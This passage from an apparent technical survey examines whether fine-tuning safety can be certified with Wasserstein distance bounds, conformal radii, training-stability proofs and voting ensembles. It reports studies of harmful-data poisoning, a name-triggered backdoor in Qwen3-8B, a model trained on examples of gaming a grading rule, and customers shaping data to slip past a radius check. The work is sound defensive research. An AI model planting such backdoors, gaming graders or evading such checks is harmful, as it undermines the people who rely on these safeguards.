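This happens because even a very large sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space far from any sampled point. Suppose embeddings of length 1 were spread evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions. Two random embeddings would be about 1.41 apart. The nearest of 5,000 samples to a new embedding would typically be 1.32 away, and the nearest of a million would still be 1.28 away. $W_1$ is at least the average distance from a new point to its nearest sample, so $W_1$ between the million samples and the distribution they came from would be at least 1.28, even though no two points can be more than 2 apart. Real embeddings cluster by subject and style, so the true distance is probably smaller, but the formula still uses all 768 dimensions.

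Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the formula in practice. The computable constants make the ball larger than necessary, and the formula does not use the sampled values. They also note that the worst-case limit can hold even when the true distribution lies outside the ball, which suggests that a smaller ball might be enough.

### Smaller balls that may miss the true distribution

If the ball contains the true distribution, the worst case over the ball bounds the average of every function at once. A user who cares about only one decision or one family of losses needs a weaker guarantee.

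Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, choose the radius using a profile function. For each possible decision, this function gives the smallest distance from the sample to any distribution under which that decision is optimal. They then take the smallest radius for which the ball contains, with high probability, at least one distribution under which the truly best decision is optimal.

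Estimating an average shows how much this can shrink the radius. Suppose the decision is a single point chosen to minimize the average squared distance to the embeddings in the pool, so the best choice is the pool mean. The smallest shift that gives the sample this mean moves every sample point by the gap between the sample mean and the pool mean. For a sample of $n$ embeddings of length 1, the root mean square of this gap is at most $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. With 5,000 examples that bound is 0.014, while the distance from the sample to the whole pool distribution could be about 1.3.

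The small ball contains a distribution with the right mean but usually not the true distribution, so the highest unsafe rate inside it is not a proven upper limit on the true unsafe rate. The rule gives a confidence region for the best decision, which doesn't help a company certify a finished model because the company has no decision left to make.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, objects that the results behind this rule hold only as the sample grows without limit while the dimension stays fixed. Gao proves a guarantee for finite samples instead. For $W_p$ with $p$ between 1 and 2, a radius $\rho_n$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, and every $\theta$ in the family at once, it holds with high probability that

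$$\mathbb E_P[f_\theta]\ \le\ \sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho_n}\mathbb E_Q[f_\theta]+\epsilon_n,$$

where the remainder $\epsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$. Both orders ignore logarithmic factors. The reason is that, for well-behaved losses, the worst case is roughly the sample average plus the radius times a measure of how steep the loss is. The error of a sample average is itself of order $1/\sqrt n$, so a radius of that order is enough to outweigh it.

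This guarantee limits the true loss, as a certificate requires, but it too does not ensure that the ball contains the true distribution $P$. It covers only the family of losses in the proof, so a company that changed its judge might need a new proof. The company also can't simply add the two parts of the radius, because if $P$ lies outside the ball around the sample, enlarging the ball by the size of the shift might not bring $Q$ inside. It would instead have to add $L$ times the shift to the limit on the loss, which requires a proved Lipschitz constant $L$.

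Gao's proof also places conditions on the unknown source. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) call these conditions "not easily verifiable" in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*. Their alternative applies to losses that depend on the input only through $k$ linear features, meaning $k$ weighted sums of its coordinates. With $n$ examples and $k$ above 2, the sampling error is of order $n^{-1/k}$, so a million examples and three features give a factor of 0.01. The guarantee limits how much worse the chosen model is than the best available one, and the true distribution may again lie outside the ball. Nobody has shown that a language model's unsafe rate depends on so few features. The single direction used by Cao and colleagues' probe cannot determine that rate alone, because their fine-tuned models complied with many requests that the probe still ranked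 as harmful.

For a finished model, the company can use a radius that covers only the shift and account for sampling error separately, by fixing $\lambda$ in advance and adding the Hoeffding correction to the limit, as with Sinha and colleagues' method. The correction is the same in any dimension. This shortcut is harder to use in DRO theory because the model is chosen using the same sample, which makes the sample loss look too low.

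The data claim needs no sampling part for the reference either, because its centre, $D_0$, is the exact set of dialogues the company used to train last quarter's model. The remaining question is how large a shift to allow.

### Measuring the distance to the new data

The company holds both sets of dialogues before it trains, so it can calculate $W(D,D_0)$ and use the result as the radius. No smaller ball around $D_0$ contains the new data, and the rule requires no assumption about where the data came from. The company can't set the radius this way for the prompt claim, because it can't measure prompts that users haven't sent yet.

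In high dimensions, however, the measured distance mostly reflects sampling noise. With the evenly spread embeddings of the earlier example, two sets of 5,000 dialogues from the same customers would be about 1.3 apart. The company can check for this by splitting last quarter's dialogues at random and measuring the distance between the halves. It cannot subtract that distance from the distance to the new data, because the bound for the data claim depends on the full distance. Using fewer coordinates would reduce the noise but could raise $K$, since two texts that look alike in ten coordinates may affect training quite differently.

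Fast approximations can be inaccurate, and if the estimate is too low, the new data can lie outside the ball. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, used one such approximation, the Sinkhorn algorithm, on simulated returns of financial assets. Only 52% of the paired calculations met the convergence test, and the average error was 25% in ten cases that had exact values for comparison. A safe shortcut is to pair the old and new dialogues one to one. The Wasserstein distance is a minimum over transport plans, so any complete pairing, even a crude one, gives an upper bound on it.

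### Cross-validation and bootstrapping

As Gao notes, practitioners often choose the radius by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, try several radii on the rest, and keep the one that performs best on the held-back part. Since both parts come from the same source, this can tune the allowance for sampling error but can't show how large future shifts in the data will be.

Long and colleagues explain that with a fixed radius, the worst-case statement still holds for every distribution inside the ball, but there is no guarantee, at any stated probability, that the true distribution is one of them. They tested fixed radii with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions with four options. The system had to return a set of options that contained the right answer for at least 90% of questions, and it had to do this for at least 90% of random calibration samples. With a radius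 of 0.002, it succeeded for 88.7% of the samples. With a radius of 0.003, it succeeded for 95.5%, but for 16% of the samples it returned all four options for every question, which always includes the right answer but doesn't help identify it.

Long and colleagues used radii ten times as large for classifying photographs, and at a radius of 0.03 the system returned all 1,000 classes in 6% of trials. This never happened when the score was a distance in metres with no upper limit. An unsafe rate cannot exceed 100%, so a certificate for it can become vacuous in the same way.

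Bootstrapping, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also recommend, resamples the existing data with replacement to estimate how much samples vary. Guo aimed for balls that contain the true distribution 95% of the time. In 25,000 simulated stock-ordering problems, bootstrapped balls contained it 91.1% of the time. In 4,000 simulated portfolio problems, they never contained it, at least as measured with the Sinkhorn approximation. The worst-case limit still held in all 4,000, because the loss was less sensitive than the radius allowed for. A user with a single problem could not have known this in advance.

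### A limit enforced by rejection

A fine-tuning provider can choose a radius, prove one certificate for the ball of that radius around the reference, and refuse to train on any data set outside it. Every data set it accepts is then inside the ball, whatever customers submit.

The provider can work backwards from the unsafe rate $c$ that it is willing to certify:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{c-g(D_0)}{K}.$$

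With a reference rate of 2%, a limit of 5% and the illustrative $K$ of 2.85 from the previous section, the radius is about 0.0105. If embeddings have length 1, about 26 of the 5,000 dialogues can be replaced by the most distant texts possible before the dataset leaves the ball. A set of 5,000 entirely new dialogues would almost certainly fall outside it, even if customers had not changed.

Instead of refusing a distant data set, the provider could train on it under supervision, test the model before release, and add the run to its list of references. Each new reference requires one full test but adds another ball, so the provider would gradually accept more of its customers' data sets.

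### A quantile of past shifts

The provider can use past jobs to choose the radius before new data arrive. Suppose it has measured the distance from $D_0$ to the data of 19 past jobs. If these distances and the next job's distance are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely, then each has the same chance of being the largest. This condition holds when the jobs are independent draws from the same population of customers. The new distance then exceeds all 19 earlier ones with probability at most 1 in 20, so a radius equal to the largest past distance covers the next data set with probability at least 95%. The argument depends only on ranks, so it works in any dimension and with any metric.

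Guo proves the general version, which belongs to a family of methods called conformal prediction. With $T$ past jobs and a failure probability $\beta$, the radius is the $k$-th smallest past distance, where

$$k=\lceil (T+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 jobs and $\beta=5\%$, $k$ is 95, so the four largest distances no longer matter. With fewer than 19 jobs, $k$ is larger than $T$, and the rule returns an infinite radius. This happened to Guo in a study of real financial data with 12 calibration periods. Our company, which fine-tunes once a quarter, would need almost five years of past shifts, while a busy provider might collect 19 in a day.

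The method can also adapt the radius to each job. Guo first trains a model to predict the distance from known features, which for a provider might be the size and subject of the data set. Guo then applies the rule to the amounts by which the distances in other past jobs exceeded their predictions. If the model predicts 0.10 for the new job and the largest excess in 19 other past jobs was 0.03, the radius is 0.13.

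Guo warns that in most applications nobody can observe the distances this rule needs, because they involve an unknown true distribution. The data claim avoids this problem because both data sets are finite and the provider has them. Guo also proves that the guarantee still holds if the provider replaces every distance with a value at least as large, provided these values are also exchangeable. Crude pairings of dialogues would meet the first condition.

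The 95% is an average over possible sets of 19 past jobs as well as over the next job. If a provider calculates the radius once and then uses it for thousands of customers, the coverage for all of them depends on the same 19 jobs. If jobs are independent, the chance that the largest of 19 distances covers less than 95% of future jobs is $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, and the chance that it covers less than 90% is 14%. The provider needs 59 past jobs to be 95% sure of covering at least 95% of future jobs, according to a formula that Long and colleagues give.

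Coverage can also be uneven across groups. In Guo's stock-ordering problems, coverage was 95.5% overall but ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand pattern and sample size. Similarly, a provider's chosen radius could cover almost all of its many customer-support jobs but a much smaller share of its few medical ones.

Exchangeability fails when data drift. If our company's dialogues move a little farther from $D_0$ every quarter, each new distance is the largest so far, and the rule fails every time. In Guo's simulation of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change, a fixed radius covered 59.3% of the steps. A radius adjusted as new results came in covered 94.9%, but took 123 steps to recover from the change. That might be acceptable for a provider with many jobs a day, but at one step per quarter, recovery would take more than thirty years.

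Guo allows the ball to be centred on a predicted distribution instead of a sample. This permits a smaller radius if the prediction is good, but a bad prediction can reduce coverage. With a deliberately wrong prediction model, the balls covered the true distribution 19.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for balls centred on the sample.

Past shifts may also differ in kind from future ones. Long and colleagues predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later and calibrated their error margin to hold 90% of the time. The 90th percentile of the error was nearly the same in Boston (23.9 metres) and Singapore (23.7 metres). But when they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning ones, the margin held only 66.9% of the time. A long record of moves between cities would not have shown how large a margin turning requires.

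### Customers who choose their data on purpose

The 1-in-20 argument fails against a customer who wants their data to fall outside the ball. Suppose the 19 past distances range from 0.05 to 0.20, so the radius is 0.20. A customer who knows or guesses this can assemble a data set at a distance of 0.25. That distance is certain to be the largest of the 20, so the probability of coverage is zero instead of 95%. A customer who doesn't know the radius may still exceed it, because data assembled to remove refusals may lie far from ordinary dialogues.

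Customers can also distort the record of past jobs. If one submits a harmless but very distant data set, its distance becomes the largest of the 19 and raises the radius for everyone after that, which may make the certified limit vacuous. With 99 past jobs, the rule ignores the four largest distances, so the same trick would take five such data sets.

The provider can remove most of the problem by setting the radius at the quantile from past jobs, keeping it fixed, and refusing any data set beyond it. If customers behave as before, it should expect to refuse at most about 5% of data sets. If they don't, it refuses more, but every data set it accepts still lies inside the ball. Exchangeability therefore affects only the refusal rate. A hostile customer can still submit the most harmful data set that fits, perhaps ordinary dialogues with a small share of harmful ones, so the certificate has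 to hold for the worst data in the ball, not just for typical data.

### What each radius costs

The radius can also consist of two numbers. Long and colleagues use a second shift model in which every example may move by up to $\eta$ and a share $\rho$ of the examples may move any distance. For a fixed model, the limit is then the worst case for $W_\infty$ at radius $\eta$, plus $\rho$. In the budget example from the section on fixed models, $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=1\%$ give a limit of $6\%+1\%=7\%$, while a $W_1$ ball of radius 0.1 gives 25%. The lower limit is valid only if the company can justify both numbers. For photographs with added noise, blur or fog, Long and colleagues chose $\eta$ and $\rho$ to suit the mildest of five levels of damage. Their most reliable method then kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels for all three kinds of damage, but got worse at higher levels.

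In the same budget example, suppose the company uses a single $W_1$ radius and a regulator accepts a limit of 10%. The company can allow a radius of 0.025 if it knows the distances and shares exactly. If it has estimated them from 330 prompts, the Hoeffding correction of 6.7 percentage points reduces the allowable radius to 0.0023. With 10,000 prompts, the correction falls to 1.2 points and the allowable radius rises to 0.019, so testing on more prompts recovers most of the lost radius. The corrected columns below assume that the company fixed each row's best $\lambda$ before drawing its prompts, and each limit holds individually with 95% confidence.

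| Radius in $W_1$ | Certified rate, shares known exactly | Certified rate from 330 prompts | Certified rate from 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.005 | 6% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| 0.02 | 9% | 15.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 21.7% | 16.2% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 31.7% | 26.2% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| 0.475 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

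## Following a change in the data through to the weights

A provider that sets its radius by dividing the allowed rise in the unsafe rate by $K$ needs a proved upper bound on $K$, but experiments can supply only lower bounds. Proving an upper bound requires tracing the effect of the change in the data through every training step to the final weights, and from the weights to the answers.

### A bound for gradient descent

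The following derivation does not come from a published source, though every step in it is standard. Take the simplest recipe, full-batch gradient descent, in which each step uses the whole data set. With $\ell(\theta,z)$ for the training loss on example $z$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\mathbb E_{z\sim D}[\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)].$$

The company trains for $T$ steps on last quarter's data $D_0$, passing through weights $\theta_t$, and for $T$ steps on the new data $D$, passing through $\theta'_t$. Both runs start from the same weights. The proof makes two assumptions about the gradient:

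- With the weights fixed, moving an example by a distance $d$ changes its gradient by at most $\kappa d$.
- With the example fixed, moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $\beta r$. (Here $\beta$ measures curvature and is not a probability of failure.)

Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the two sets of weights after $t$ steps. One step adds at most $\eta$ times the difference between the two average gradients, and that difference has two sources:

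$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t+\eta\underbrace{\big\|\mathbb E_{D_0}\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)-\mathbb E_{D_0}\nabla\ell(\theta'_t,z)\big\|}_{\text{same data, different weights}}+\eta\underbrace{\big\|\mathbb E_{D_0}\nabla\ell(\theta'_t,z)-\mathbb E_{D}\nabla\ell(\theta'_t,z)\big\|}_{\text{same weights, different data}}.$$

The difference in weights contributes at most $\beta\delta_t$. For the difference in data, move the examples along the best transport plan, which changes the average gradient by at most $\kappa W_1(D,D_0)$. Together,

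$$\delta_{t+1}\le(1+\eta\beta)\,\delta_t+\eta\kappa\,W_1(D,D_0).$$

Since $\delta_0=0$, summing the geometric series gives

$$\delta_T\ \le\ \frac{\kappa\,W_1(D,D_0)}{\beta}\Big((1+\eta\beta)^T-1\Big).$$

Finally, suppose that moving the weights by $r$ changes the unsafe rate by at most $L_\theta r$. Then

$$R_{A(D)}(P)\ \le\ R_{A(D_0)}(P)+\underbrace{\frac{L_\theta\kappa}{\beta}\Big((1+\eta\beta)^T-1\Big)}_{K}\,W_1(D,D_0),$$

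which is the data claim (b). The last factor in $K$ depends only on the number of steps and on $\eta\beta$:

| Training steps | $\eta\beta=0.001$ | $\eta\beta=0.01$ | $\eta\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.22 | 6.3 | $1.9\times10^{8}$ |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 21,000 | $2.5\times10^{41}$ |

Suppose $L_\theta\kappa/\beta$ is 0.1 and the provider allows a rise of 3 percentage points. After 1,000 steps, the radius is 0.17 if $\eta\beta=0.001$, but 0.000014 if $\eta\beta=0.01$. Replacing one of 5,000 dialogues with the most distant text can move the data set by 0.0004, which could take it outside the smaller ball. Even 0.01 is cautious, since gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss converges for any $\eta\beta$ below 2.

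No proof from the same assumptions can remove the exponential growth. For a model with one weight and the loss $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\theta^2+\kappa z\theta$, shifting every example $z$ by the same amount makes the gap between the two runs equal the bound at every step.

If the loss curves upwards in every direction by at least some $\mu>0$ and the learning rate is small enough, each step shrinks the existing gap by a factor of $1-\eta\mu$, and the gap never exceeds $\kappa W_1/\mu$, however long the training lasts. *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves bounds of this kind for randomised training, under conditions on the shape of the loss. Its Wasserstein distance compares the distributions of the trained weights, and its two data sets differ in one example.

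A language model's loss does not curve upwards everywhere. The company could make it do so by adding a penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\rho$ is larger than $\beta$. The gap would then stay below $\kappa W_1/(\rho-\beta)$, but a penalty this strong would probably keep the support bot from learning much about support.

Real training runs also use small random batches. If the company pairs each old dialogue with a new one and both runs see their dialogues in the same random order, the bound still holds for the gap averaged over orders, because the average shift in a batch is, in expectation, the same as in the full dataset. Many fine-tuning runs use Adam or one of its variants, which rescale each weight's gradient using past gradients, and the bound does not carry over directly to them.

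$\kappa$ depends on the ground metric. It is large if the encoder embeds refusals close to compliant answers. It equals 1 if the embeddings are unnormalised gradients, but only at the weights where the company computed those gradients.

### Small shares of harmful data

Even if someone proved a small $K$ for some model, metric and recipe, experiments could still refute the assumptions behind the proof, because every Wasserstein ball of moderate size contains contaminated data.

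Replacing a share $\alpha$ of the data moves the data set by at most $\alpha$ times the largest distance between any two texts, measured in $W_1$. For embeddings of length 1 that distance is at most 2, so replacing 1% of the data with harmful examples gives a data set within 0.02 of the original. If training on that mixture gives an unsafe rate of $u$, then no sound certificate that covers the same training recipe and every data set within 0.02 of the original can give an upper limit below $u$, whatever the method of proof.

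Several groups have measured $u$ for larger shares. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves, then fine-tuned it for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, mostly school maths problems from GSM8K. A moderation model graded its answers to 1,000 harmful instructions. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar experiment with Llama-3-8B, also using 1,000 examples and GSM8K.

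| Harmful share | Largest possible shift in $W_1$ | Harmful score, Llama-2-7B | Harmful score, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 27.5% | |
| 10% | 0.2 | 45.8% | 16.2% |
| 15% | 0.3 | 56.2% | |
| 20% | 0.4 | 67.0% | |
| 30% | 0.6 | | 57.3% |
| 50% | 1.0 | | 71.3% |

For the Llama-2 recipe, a certificate of radius 0.1 around the clean maths data must therefore allow at least 27.5%, and $K$ is at least 2.2. Llama-3-8B was more resistant, and its 30% row gives a $K$ of at least 0.9.

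The kind of harmful data can matter more than the share. Wang, Huang and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on AdvBench, another list of harmful requests. When 5% of the training data was harmful, the score was 7.5% if the harmful examples came from the BeaverTails collection and 74.6% if they came from LLM-LAT, so a company that tested only the BeaverTails mixture would have had no warning of the higher score. The two training sets differ in 5% of their examples, so they are at most 0.1 apart, and $K$ is at least 6.7 around the BeaverTails set.

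Shrinking the radius to 0.02 does not exclude every known attack. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), examples that looked benign but contained harmful training material still weakened safety when they made up 5% or 1% of the data.

### Trying to exclude the bad mixtures

Measuring distance with $W_\infty$ would exclude most such mixtures, because every new example would have to lie near an old one. But it would also exclude next quarter's dialogues unless the radius were very large. In the earlier example with evenly spread embeddings, two sets of 5,000 dialogues from the same customers were about 1.3 apart in $W_1$, so they are at least that far apart in $W_\infty$. A $W_\infty$ ball of radius 1.3 would let every dialogue move by up to 1.3, where the maximum possible distance is 2, and there is probably a harmful text within that distance of almost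 every dialogue.

Even small changes can teach a model something new. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of integers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

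They explain the effect with a small regression model. In the 5,000 poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, and training links the hidden trait mostly to the task. Ordinary lists contain the same task without the trait, so adding them links the trait to the trigger. With the training set fixed at 30,000, the German rate was 0% when no lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and 0% when all were.

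This is a problem for a certificate based on distance. A poisoned list and an ordinary one differ only in a name and some digits, so a sentence encoder would probably place them close together. Changing 30% of the examples slightly could then produce the backdoor while staying inside a $W_\infty$ ball of modest radius. The effect peaks when only some of the examples are poisoned, so the company also could not find the worst case by testing a fully poisoned set.

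Answering in German is harmless, but Clarke and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect with misalignment. Their training examples showed the assistant gaming a grading rule under a system prompt that asked it to. Qwen3-8B trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, about the same as the model before fine-tuning. The figure was 15.7% when these examples made up 20% of the data and the rest was clean. The rate did not change under an ordinary system prompt. A certificate for ordinary prompts could therefore hold for a model with this backdoor, as it could for the "magic words" model.

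Forbidden moves, which put an infinite distance between harmless and harmful examples, also exclude openly harmful mixtures. They do not exclude the number lists, because no label on the text would mark one as dangerous. They also do not exclude the damaging examples that *DataShield* finds in Alpaca and Dolly.

Filtering removes suspicious examples before training. *GradShield* (2026) tests a filter on sets of 1,000 examples, of which 10% to 90% are harmful. In the hardest case, two rounds of filtering lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 25%, a large improvement that still leaves the model far from safe.

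A filter also makes the proof harder. It becomes part of the training recipe $A$, so $K$ has to cover filtering and training together. Most filters keep or drop an example depending on which side of a threshold it falls, so a tiny change to an example can determine whether it is included. Filtering can also make the mixture worse. For example, reducing an almost fully poisoned set of number lists to one with 30% poison could strengthen the backdoor.

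Some defences change the training instead. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports one whose harm scores stay about the same on Qwen-3.5-4B as the harmful share of the data rises from 5% to 50%. On two text-classification tasks, it had the lowest harm of all the defences at every share, and its accuracy was within a few points of the best.

A small $K$ would produce a flat curve, but a flat curve is evidence only about the mixtures tested. *Panacea* proposes a defence of the same name, which computes a change to the weights during fine-tuning and adds it at the end. With this defence, the AdvBench score was 1.5% after fine-tuning with 10% harmful data from BeaverTails, but 41.7% when the 10% came from LLM-LAT. The certified ball would contain both data sets, so the limit would have to cover the worse result.

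### Keeping safety data in the training mix

Chen and colleagues prove a bound that avoids measuring the shift in the fine-tuning data. The developer trains on the task and on a set of safety examples at once, minimising

$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\times\text{loss on proxy safety data}.$$

The safety data are a proxy because most developers do not publish the data they used for the original safety training. The safety gap $G_s$ is the trained model's loss on the original safety data minus the smallest loss any model could have. The theorem gives

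$$G_s=\mathcal O\!\big(\tfrac1\lambda\big)+\mathcal O\big(\mathrm{TV}\big)+\mathcal O\big(\mathrm{KL}\big),$$

where $\mathcal O$ hides constant factors. The total variation (TV) and KL terms compare the proxy with the original safety data, both in their prompts and in their answers. They do not compare one fine-tuning set with another.

The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the original safety data with the proxy. If no answer has a loss above $C_p$, this costs at most a multiple of $C_p$ times the total variation.
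2. Use the fact that training found the best possible weights. The proxy's own answers were also an option, so the trained model's combined loss cannot be higher than theirs. Its excess loss on the proxy data is then at most $2C_p/\lambda$.
3. Switch back to the original safety data, which adds another total variation term and the KL divergence between the two sets of answers.

The task data do not appear in the final bound, so in principle the bound covers every fine-tuning set, including fully harmful ones. In this respect it resembles the data claim with an unlimited radius. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which nobody can guarantee for a language model.

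The constants make the bound vacuous in practice. The safety gap $G_s$ is an average KL divergence, so by Pinsker's inequality the unsafe rate on the original safety prompts exceeds that of the ideal answers by at most $\sqrt{G_s/2}$. This guarantees an excess of at most 10 percentage points only if $G_s$ is at most 0.02. An answer of 145 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a loss of 100. With $C_p=100$, the term $2C_p/\lambda$ falls to 0.02 only at $\lambda=10{,}000$, or ten thousand safety examples for every task example.

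Chen and colleagues used the theorem to predict trends. They trained Llama-2-7B on Orca as stand-in safety data, then fine-tuned it with different proxies for that data. Alpaca-GPT-4, whose answers come from the same model as Orca's, gave a smaller safety gap than Alpaca, which has the same prompts but answers from an older model. Using Orca itself as the proxy gave an even smaller gap.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, apply the theorem to proxy data that the model writes itself. They have an aligned model write safety-related requests and answer them, then rewrite the unsafe answers and mix the result into the fine-tuning data. If the mixture contains a share $r$ of safety data, then $\lambda=r/(1-r)$. They use $r=0.1$, so $\lambda=1/9$. With $C_p=100$, the first term of the bound would be 1,800, but the gap cannot exceed 100.

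The method nevertheless works well. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across four sets of test prompts after fine-tuning on each of five harmless tasks.

| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails as safety data | Safety data written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.95% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

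Only OLMo2's developers had released the original safety data. Mixing those data in gave 0.60%, slightly worse than mixing in the model's own data. Public data from BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe. A poor proxy for the original data can therefore reduce safety, which is consistent with the mismatch terms in the theorem.

Fang and colleagues argue that the mismatch between their synthetic prompts and the original ones is small because the two sets are semantically similar. But similar embeddings do not imply a small KL divergence or total variation, since neither measure depends on how close two different texts are. The experiments support the method, but the theorem does not give the company a number it could certify.

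### Damage that starts slowly

Springer and colleagues prove a result in the opposite direction, a lower bound on the damage. They measure safety as the average log-probability that the model assigns to good answers, and they assume that the starting model is optimal by this measure. Their result holds early in training, under three conditions:

- Safety is sensitive to only a few directions in the space of weights, and in those directions it is very sensitive.
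- The fine-tuning gradient at the start is almost perpendicular to these directions, so the first steps look harmless.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions with a strength of at least $\gamma$.

The last condition works like a constant sideways acceleration. After a training time $t$ (roughly, the learning rate times the number of steps), the path has drifted into the sensitive directions by an amount proportional to $\gamma t^2$. Near an optimum, the loss of safety grows with the square of the displacement. Together these give

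$$\text{loss of safety}\ \ge\ \text{constant}\times\lambda\gamma^2t^4,$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the smallest curvature in the sensitive directions. Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum by 16.

The fourth-power law also requires a tighter bound on the error than the theorem about the loss of safety provides by itself. That theorem allows an error proportional to the cube of the total change in the weights. Since that change grows in proportion to $t$ at first, the error can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small.

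If the conditions hold, checks at the start of training can be misleading. A ground metric built from gradients at the original weights might assign a small distance between a damaging data set and a harmless one, because neither moves the model in a sensitive direction at first. Any claim about the data that is meant to cover long training would have to allow for the later drift.

The experiments do not test the growth rate. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven data sets, and a judge model rated the harmfulness of the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, Llama's average was 1.11 before training, 1.38 after 100 random maths problems, 3.70 after 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their gradients, and 4.51 after openly harmful data. They state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but with LoRA the Llama model scored 1.10 after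 the maths problems and also after a set of dialogue summaries, slightly below its 1.11 before training.

They did find that the sensitive directions are few, as the theory requires. They also computed an overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights along those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous data sets from the safe ones, but it missed the 100 chosen Alpaca examples. With LoRA, it showed no clear relation to harm. Since the score uses the change in the weights, the developer has to train the model before computing it.

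### Tracking every reachable weight

A few methods produce sound numerical certificates for changed training data, but they mostly bound the number of examples that change rather than the Wasserstein distance.

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) extend the approach of *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, following all possible training runs at once. They keep a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each step they bound the gradient of every example over all weights within the limits, then widen the limits to cover the worst choice of $n$ altered examples. If an adversary can insert arbitrary examples, they also cap every gradient, since a single example could otherwise have an unlimited effect. The final limits contain every model that training could have produced, provided the starting weights, the order of the data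 and the settings stay fixed.

This avoids the constants $\kappa$ and $\beta$, but the limits can widen quickly. In a small test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a model with 10 weights on 128 points in a plane and let the adversary flip one label. The fast method took 2.2 seconds and gave limits with a total width of 339.7. An exact method took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3. Trying every possible flip confirmed that each exact limit was attainable, so the fast limits were 22 times wider than necessary. Much of the excess width occurs because the fast method lets the adversary alter different examples for each weight.

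One of their experiments comes close to a Wasserstein data claim. They trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to predict household electricity use, let the adversary alter all 10,000 examples slightly, and obtained a non-vacuous bound on the error. Letting every example move by up to a fixed amount makes the set of possible data sets essentially a $W_\infty$ ball.

Language models combine most of the features that loosen these limits. Sosnin and colleagues found that the guarantees weaken as networks get wider and deeper, and are especially loose for cross-entropy loss with many classes. Even to sort handwritten digits into ten classes, they first had to compress each image to 32 numbers. A language model has billions of weights and uses the same loss to choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

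### Letting many models vote

Ghitu and Wicker get certificates for real language models because their proof does not follow the training. In their scheme, models trained on separate shards of the data vote on each token. The proof assumes that a single altered example gives the adversary full control of one model, so computing the certificate only requires counting votes.

Suppose 14 of 20 models vote to begin an answer with "Sorry", 3 vote for "Sure", and 3 vote for other words. An adversary who wants "Sure" does best to convert the "Sorry" voters. After five conversions the count is 9 to 8 for "Sorry", and after six it is 8 to 9. The adversary must alter examples in at least six shards, so the answer is certified against any five changes.

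They trained 20 models this way on Anthropic's public preference data, in which people chose between pairs of answers. The table gives the share of test prompts for which they certified that the first token of the model's answer could not become the first token of a given unsafe answer.

| Model | 1 altered example | 5 altered examples | 9 altered examples | 9 altered examples, prompts certified jointly |
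|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% | 92.6% |

The joint figures are higher because the adversary has to succeed on many prompts with one altered data set. When each prompt has its own certificate, the adversary may choose a different set of nine examples for every prompt. Joint certification is closer to the data claim, which is about one model's unsafe rate over all prompts.

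In practice the vote protected against much larger changes than the certificate covers. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data with a known attack that makes a model mention a chosen name. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single OLMo-1B model and 5.7% of the time against the 20 voting models.

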